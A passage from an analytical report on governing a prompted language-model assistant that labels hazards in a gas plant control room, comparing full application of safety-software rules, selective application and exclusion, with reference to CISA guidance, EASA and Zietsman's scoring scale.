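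While it waits, the plant can avoid running with a known fault by restoring the previous version of the prompt, which has already passed its tests, or by switching the assistant off. CISA and its partners recommend failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual work, and thresholds for using them. Switching off is safe only if operators can still manage without the assistant, and CISA and its partners also warn that relying on AI may erode the skills they need to do so. The plant could keep operators in practice by running one shift a month without the assistant.

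Some corrections will still need new wording, perhaps because the previous version has the same fault and the plant can't do without the assistant. A plan that the assessor has approved in advance can specify which of these edits may go ahead after a short test. The objection is a good reason to prepare such a plan, but not to allow uncontrolled edits to the prompt.

### Three positions on the gas plant

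**Full application** would treat the prompt as safety software whenever the plant relies on the label. Zietsman comes closest to this position, arguing that companies should treat such documents as certification artefacts and that approval should lapse unless the company can show that it still holds. But Zietsman would also scale the requirements to the risk, so it is hard to find anyone who wants every rule to apply to every prompt.

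For the gas plant, this position is stricter than it looks. If the label counts towards the plant's safety target at the level of a safety instrumented system, the standards require evidence about the model as well as the prompt, and a general-purpose model doesn't come with that evidence. Applying the rules in full would therefore keep the label out of the safety function in practice.

**Selective application** would match the controls to the harm a wrong output could do. Zietsman's provisional scale requires 6 points out of 7 for high-risk uses and 3.5 for minimal-risk ones, although no file in the sample would reach the higher mark. The draft of EASA's next Concept Paper takes a similar approach to whole systems, allowing off-the-shelf language models only in applications of limited criticality.

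In the gas plant, code would apply the rules about detectors and could always raise a label to SHUTDOWN. The model would interpret notes and write explanations, and its output could increase caution but never reduce it. A wrong output could then distract the operator or fail to pass on a useful warning, but it couldn't cancel an alarm. The plant would still review and retest prompt edits, with most of the effort going to the notes. Deciding which outputs matter is difficult. Line 5 looked harmless because it was only about length, so the plant has to judge each line by what the resulting output can do.

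**Exclusion** would bar prompted models from safety functions. CISA and its partners take essentially this view for safety decisions in industrial plants, and Ramos Silva and Burke reach a similar conclusion for emergency stops on drones. Agencies in seven countries back the guidance, which CISA issued on 3 December 2025, but they are responsible for security and law enforcement, not process safety. The guidance is also a year old, and models have improved much since. The agencies' worry about fabricated information is still reasonable for a system that nobody can fully verify.

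Exclusion is the simplest position to enforce. It does not remove the assistant from the control room, because the same guidance accepts AI that supports operators' decisions. The guidance recommends passing advice from more passive systems through an existing change management process. That would work for a suggestion to replace a pump next month, but an operator with two rising gas readings has no time to go through that process.

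| | Full application | Selective application | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the label count towards the risk target? | Yes, with evidence for the model as well as the prompt | Only the part that ordinary code decides | No |
| What does an edit to line 5 need? | Analysis, review and complete retesting | Review, and tests of what the output can still affect | Nothing, if the assistant has no safety role on paper |
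| Where is it weakest? | The supplier's evidence is missing | Someone may misjudge which outputs matter | Operators may rely on the label anyway |

The last column shows why exclusion has to be combined with one of the other positions. If the plant gives the label no credit but leaves it on the screen, a bad edit can still double the risk of an explosion, as in the earlier calculation. The plant should therefore apply selective controls to the prompt even if it accepts CISA's advice. It would still have to get its factor of 5 from another source, such as a better trip, which would be easier to defend than a better prompt.
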